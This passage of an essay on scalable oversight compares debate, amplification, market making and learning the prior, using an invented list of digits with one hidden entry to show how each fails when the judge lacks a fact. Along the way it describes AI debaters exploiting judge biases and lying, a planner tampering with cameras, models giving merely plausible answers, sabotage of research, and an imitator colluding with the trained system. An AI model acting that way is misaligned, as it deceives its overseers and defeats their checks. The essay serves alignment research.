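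In the paper's analysis of optimal play, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent, so in theory the judge has to read only one contribution. During training, she has more to do than in market making, because she must record a decision after every turn and later evaluate each one. The mathematics also assumes that she knows exactly how likely everything is given what she has read, which people don't, so she lacks facts but never reasoning depth or knowledge of method. Hubinger's formal judge is nearly the opposite, because she has the full question but time for only a few steps of reasoning.

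Even this ideal judge can end up with the wrong answer. Suppose she is choosing between two treatments and currently prefers the worse one. One fact that takes little effort to establish favours the better treatment, another such fact seems to refute the first, and only a third fact shows that the refutation is mistaken. In the paper's example, the effort required for the third fact is 100 times the value of choosing correctly. The first copy predicts that another copy will refute its argument and that defending it would take too much effort, so it doesn't mention the better treatment. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed the effort of defending the right answer, but they haven't yet. If that effort is the time she needs to understand the third fact, the loss could be largest on the questions hardest to explain to her.

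## One missing fact in all three procedures

A judge can eventually understand a difficult third fact if she puts in enough effort, but she cannot learn other facts however hard she works. A made-up example, which none of the proposals uses, shows what each procedure does in that case. The judge is asked for the sum of 1,024 digits, each from 0 to 9. She can look up every digit except the 700th, about which she has no evidence, while the AI systems can see them all. The question is trivial apart from this gap. It resembles Shah's adding problem, except that his judge could look up any number.

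### A sum with one hidden digit

Suppose the visible digits add up to 4,597 and the hidden one is 3. The true total is 4,600, but as far as the judge knows, it could be anything from 4,597 to 4,606.

In a debate, Alice says the list totals 4,600 and Bob says it totals 4,605. They keep halving the list, and after 10 rounds they reach entry 700, which Alice says is 3 and Bob says is 8. The debate has narrowed the dispute as it should. Irving and colleagues ask the judge to name the debater who gave the most true, useful information, but on this entry she can't tell who that is. If she tosses a coin, the true and false totals win equally often, so training favours neither. If she has a habit, such as believing the higher number, the debaters learn to exploit it and claim the entry is 9, whatever it really is.

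The visible entries still limit what Bob can claim. He can't claim a total of 5,000, because entry 700 would have to be 403, and it is a single digit. The harm therefore depends on the question. The judge doesn't need entry 700 to decide whether the total exceeds 4,000, but if the question is whether the total is odd or even, the answer depends on the hidden digit and she can again do no better than chance.

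In amplification, a person at the bottom of the tree is asked "What is entry 700?" and finds a blank. If she guesses 5, the people above her add it to the rest, and the person at the top reports 4,602 without knowing that part of it is a guess. If she answers "unknown", the people above her need to know how to handle a missing entry. If they just pass "unknown" upward, the person at the top reports "unknown" even though the other 1,023 entries were available. If they instead pass up a subtotal and a note that one digit is missing, the person at the top can correctly say that the total is between 4,597 and 4,606. The people in the tree have the same facts in both cases, so the difference is method knowledge.

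The model in amplification can see the 3, but it is trained to match the person's answer, so it learns not to report the 3. If she tries to get around this by asking the model for the entry and repeating its reply, her answer will match any digit the model gives, so training doesn't favor 3 over 7. The "100 + 100" loop has the same problem.

In market making, the adversary can take the judge through the visible entries or cite the predictor's answers for shorter lists. A calibrated judge, whose probabilities match how often she turns out to be right, ends up assigning 10% to each of ten possible totals. If she must give a single total, she picks one of the ten at random, and the predictor in *AI safety via market making* does best by giving each of them 10%. Under a logarithmic score, its penalty is 3.3 bits per question. If it instead used the information available to it and put 91% on 4,600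 and 1% on each of the others, its average penalty would rise to 6.0 bits.

The predictor therefore learns probabilities that reflect the judge's ignorance, so a user who sees them can at least see that the answer is uncertain. But a user who asks for a single answer gets a single total, drawn at random from the predictor's distribution, that has a 90% chance of being wrong.

### Why no verdict can depend on the fact

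The problem arises whatever the details of the three procedures. Suppose two worlds differ only in entry 700, which is 3 in one and 8 in the other, and the judge has the same evidence in both. In either world, a debater can write that the entry is 3 or that it is 8, and can add any supporting story. The judge's verdict depends only on her evidence and what the debaters write, so she gives the same exchange the same verdict in both worlds.

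The debaters know whether the entry is 3 or 8, but this doesn't help them, because the rules and rewards are the same in both cases. Best play by both sides fixes the average result of a zero-sum game, so the debater who argues for 3 will win equally often whichever digit is true. In amplification and market making, the models' rewards also depend only on the judge's answers and the models' own outputs, so training doesn't favour the true digit.

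More time or a better way of judging wouldn't help the judge, because even an algorithm with unlimited computing power couldn't find the answer from her evidence alone. Both debaters know the answer but can't prove it to her, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater can find the flaw.

A model might still tell the truth, perhaps because its earlier training made it inclined to. The procedure would not have caused this honesty and could even undo it. If the judge started to trust whatever the debaters said about hidden entries, debaters could win by lying about them.

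### What breaks the symmetry

The argument assumes that a debater can say the same things just as easily in both worlds. This is often false outside made-up examples.

The simplest exception is a source that the judge trusts. If a sealed record of entry 700 exists and Alice can have it opened, she can show that the entry is a 3, and Bob can't show that it is an 8. The verified quotations in the story debates worked this way. But a source helps only if its content depends on the fact in dispute. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The prediction model may in effect contain the information that the cameras were tampered with,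 but a person watching the footage sees the same thing whether or not the tampering happened.

The judge may also know something related to the missing fact. Suppose she knows that whoever compiled the list chose the last digit to make the total a multiple of 10. The visible digits add up to 4,597, so entry 700 must be 3. If she knew only that the total was even, she could rule out 8 but would still have five possible digits. In debate or market making, a debater or the adversary can point out the connection if she misses it. In amplification, the person who receives "What is entry 700?" sees neither the total nor the other entries, so someone handling a higher-level question has to think of using the rule.

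A lie can also be hard to keep consistent. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes considered a model that has learned a language only from texts in that language, where nobody has another translation to check the model's against. She suspected that even here a lying model would soon contradict itself. If it claimed that the word for bread meant "river", its translations would soon describe people baking and buttering rivers. A judge who doesn't know the language would still notice the error, because she knows that people don't bake or butter rivers.

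When the lie is about a single digit, the liar only has to keep saying 8. Questioning separate copies wouldn't help, since they can all say 8 too. Even an elaborate lie goes undetected if it never involves anything the judge knows. Cross-examination catches only contradictions, and copies that answer from the same invented story won't contradict each other.

Christiano had a related worry that, during training, developers might reward a model for being right where they can check, and for being plausible and consistent where they can't. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* discusses what he called the instrumental policy, in which the model gives descriptions that merely seem plausible to people. Such a model can use everything it knows about the world and the checks to keep its answers consistent. Consistency checks should therefore work best against dishonest models that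 are not much more capable than whoever designs the checks.

Finally, somebody may be able to check the missing fact later. Suppose that a debater gains a point for winning and loses one for losing, and that the judge tosses a coin to decide who is right about entry 700. In a randomly chosen 5% of debates, somebody later reveals the entry and corrects the verdict. The honest debater then gains an average of 0.05 points per debate, and the liar loses as much. Over 10,000 debates, the honest debater should gain about 500 points, which is five times the typical variation due to chance. Rare checks can be enough to reward honesty, provided that the debaters can't tell in advance which entries somebody will reveal.

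Some facts can't be checked this way. Christiano's 2020 example was a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next, and may do so by working out what she is thinking. Anyone can compare its predictions with what she says, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" like that. Christiano called such information inaccessible, unless a model trained on things people can check would also report it correctly. He expected amplification and debate to run into some inaccessible information eventually, so he doubted that either would be enough on its own.

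### A judge who may answer "I don't know"

In the original model of debate with an oracle, the oracle standing in for the judge always answered yes or no, so the model could not represent ignorance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to represent what the debaters know, and lets both oracles answer "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question the judge's oracle can, and some others.

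Without a further assumption, the human oracle might know too little to be useful. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore assume that every answer from the debaters' oracle can be replaced by a longer computation that consults only the human oracle. A function gives the number of steps this takes for a question of a given length. A person could thus confirm, in many small steps, whatever the debaters know immediately.

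Suppose Alice's argument has a million steps, and each would take a million smaller steps to spell out for a person, so the full version would have a trillion. In the simplest recursive protocol, she first writes out only the million steps that the debaters understand. Bob points to one that he disputes, Alice spells out that step, and Bob points to a mistake in the new list. The judge then checks one small step, and Alice has written about two million steps instead of a trillion.

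Many questions a judge can't answer on her own still fit the assumption. She doesn't know the product of two 40-digit numbers, but she can check each of the 1,600 single-digit products and the additions that combine them. A number in a published table also fits, since she can look it up. A radiologist's ability to spot tumours fits too, at least in principle, if the scans and diagnoses the radiologist learned from still exist and the judge can inspect any of them, though this could take an enormous amount of work.

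Entry 700 doesn't fit, however much computation is allowed. The debaters' oracle answers 3 or 8 depending on the world, but the human oracle gives the same answers in both. A computation that consults only the human oracle must therefore reach the same result in both worlds and be wrong in one of them. The same is true of the radiologist if her hospital has deleted the scans and no similar collection exists, because she still has the skill but nobody can retrace how she got it.

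This also limits the argument that a human-readable version of an AI system's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer. That argument compares two ways of processing the same input, so it doesn't apply to a person who never receives the input.

Even when the assumption holds, Alice can defeat the recursive protocol with an obfuscated argument, by filling in answers that neither debater can check. One idea in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to let Bob test whether she has the knowledge she claims. If she claims to know which ranges contain a huge number's prime factors, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of her which ranges contain the product's factors. If the copy bluffs, he can reveal the primes. This works only if the copy can't tell that the number was planted, and for some problems nobody can create a question with a known answer. A commenter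 pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. The reply accepted that this would count against Alice only if the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody had a useful way to formalise that condition.

### Learning from more data than a judge can read

If the judge's missing knowledge comes from a large collection of data, the debaters don't have to take her through all of it. In 2020 Christiano proposed an alternative called learning the prior, where a prior is what somebody believes before seeing the data. The aim is to answer new questions as a person would if she had started from her own prior and learned from every example.

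Suppose that the data are a billion past questions with known answers. The procedure searches for a background text, Z, that describes how the world works in the relevant area. The judge has two small tasks. She says how plausible Z is before seeing any data, and, for a single question x, she says how likely an answer y would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, so that she doesn't have to repeat them a billion times. The search then looks for the Z with the highest score:

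log Prior(Z) + the sum, over all the examples, of log P(y | x, Z)

The first term rewards texts that she finds plausible, and the second rewards texts that would have led her to the known answers. She then reads the winning text and uses it to answer questions whose answers nobody knows. A final model learns to predict her answers. She never has to consider more than one example at a time.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some of the new huskies stand on grass. A model trained in the ordinary way may learn that a husky is any picture with white pixels in its lower half. That rule fits the labelled photos just as well as the rule "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" does. More photos on snow wouldn't help choose between the two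 rules, but a person's prior would, because people expect a breed's name to describe the dog rather than the ground.

A bad prior does great harm only when few or no examples distinguish the rules. Suppose the judge thinks the description of the dog is 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about snow. Both fit the labelled photos equally well, so her opinion decides. But if she had preferred a wrong rule by the same factor, ten photos that each favoured the right one two to one would have been enough to outweigh her opinion (2^10 is 1,024).

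This judgment takes some knowledge, though less than classifying the dogs. Barnes assumes that the labellers are familiar with dogs and know what a breed is, but not what every breed looks like. She thinks the task would still be fairly straightforward in theory, but trickier in practice, if they had never seen a dog. They also have to understand the text and apply it to a photo. For example, a comparison with a wolf is little help to someone who doesn't know what a wolf looks like. Somebody must also have already labelled the first set of photos correctly.

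The procedure can supply general knowledge but not the particulars of a case. For example, the judge in the malpractice dispute might have the records of 10,000 patients on warfarin. She needn't have heard of INR, because the text could include the fact that patients with a high INR bleed more often, and the records would raise the text's score. But she couldn't learn this patient's INR from the records. If thousands of older lists showed that entry 700 always repeats entry 699, the judge could infer the missing digit. If the digit were unrelated to the other entries and the older lists, she would still give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance.

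Finding a good text may be much harder than training a model on the data directly. The text could also be too long to read, so Christiano suggested replacing it with something like a library and having two models debate what to predict if everything in the library were true. The models could quote short passages, so the judge wouldn't have to understand the rest. But she would then also need whatever debate requires of a judge.

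Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes notes that it is probably much easier to teach someone to recognise a breed with examples than with a description, and that instructions about how proteins fold would be harder still to write. One of her alternatives to written instructions is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could use parts labelled "fluffy coat" and "pointy ears" to identify huskies without learning to interpret pixels. However, a snow detector labelled as a husky detector would pass every test on the original photos. To catch the error, the judge would have to notice that the detector fires without any sign of ears or a tail, and know enough to find this suspicious.

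Even judging how plausible a text is may be hard. *Learning the smooth prior*, by Irving, Shah and Hubinger, publishes notes that Irving wrote in January 2021. He saw an obstacle in assigning joint probabilities to similar statements. Suppose a text states that huskies have pointed ears and that their ears stand upright. If the judge gives each statement a 50% chance and multiplies, the pair gets 25%, even though the second statement adds little to the first. A long text would contain many overlapping claims, and the judge can't consider them all together. Irving also suspected that the best version of the method might be a form of debate with cross-examination, but he was less convinced by the time he finished writing.

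### The assumption of good human input

Even with all this help, the judge will get some leaf judgments wrong. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show about such mistakes in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. They assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions people actually have to judge.

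Debate tries to reach the same result as an ideal process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge settle every branch. Running that process would be impractical, so debate follows only one branch. But if the judge lacks a fact that a branch depends on, even the ideal process gets that branch wrong, and a debate protocol that imitates it perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

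Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, because they expect random ones to average out during training. This is reasonable if the judge is right more often than not. If she is right 60% of the time, the honest side has about a 97% chance of winning most of 100 debates. If she is right exactly half the time, as with entry 700, her errors still average out, but they leave no signal for the model to learn from. If she always fills a blank with 0, the error is systematic, and the model learns to say 0.

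In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a model imitates the human judges, so the developer has to limit both the people's systematic errors and the model's systematic errors in imitating them. To check for the people's errors, they suggest trial debates. In mathematics, the developer could compare the verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Where nobody has the answers, the developer could look for known biases, but unknown ones would remain. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

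The main danger with the imitating model is that it might deliberately misrepresent the people it imitates, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. It doesn't need superhuman abilities to imitate people, so a developer might be able to show that it isn't capable of such a scheme. This would rule out deliberate deception, but a model that faithfully imitates people who lack a fact will lack it too.

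The sketch covers conceptual and experimental questions about AI research and leaves out value judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to cause less trouble on these questions, but they still expect cognitive biases and reasoning errors. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong.

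### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving developed the last of these suggestions in 2025. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works whichever questions, up to a fraction ε, are answered wrongly.

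Suppose people read the 1,024 digits, a computer adds them up, and ε is 1%. Bob can rewrite 10 of the digits, changing each by at most 9, so he can move the total by up to 90. Alice can still defend the claim that the total exceeds 4,000, but not that it is exactly 4,600, even if the judge can read every entry. The exact total depends on every digit, so a single error is enough to defeat any argument for it. The same kind of fragility caused trouble for prover-estimator debate.

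The rule depends heavily on which questions ε refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer half their debates towards those questions. The judge would then be wrong half the time. Developers can see which questions their debaters end on, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Bob's rule may also be too long to write down. Irving's solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is for the developers to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it about each question separately. They can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid that.

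When a commenter asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers, the reply gave two methods. Developers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions and count how often the ordinary answers were wrong. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method measures how much caution is possible while the system still makes useful progress, which may be less than the judge's errors require.

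The same commenter raised a more basic difficulty. Suppose people could tell whether any computer program would ever stop, and the debate was about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions would be relevant to that program, so Bob could reject every one of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without asking anybody. The same problem arises for many individual facts, such as whether a surgeon ordered a second scan. If only a few questions are relevant to the scan, Bob can overrule the judge on all of them, even when she has the file in front of her.
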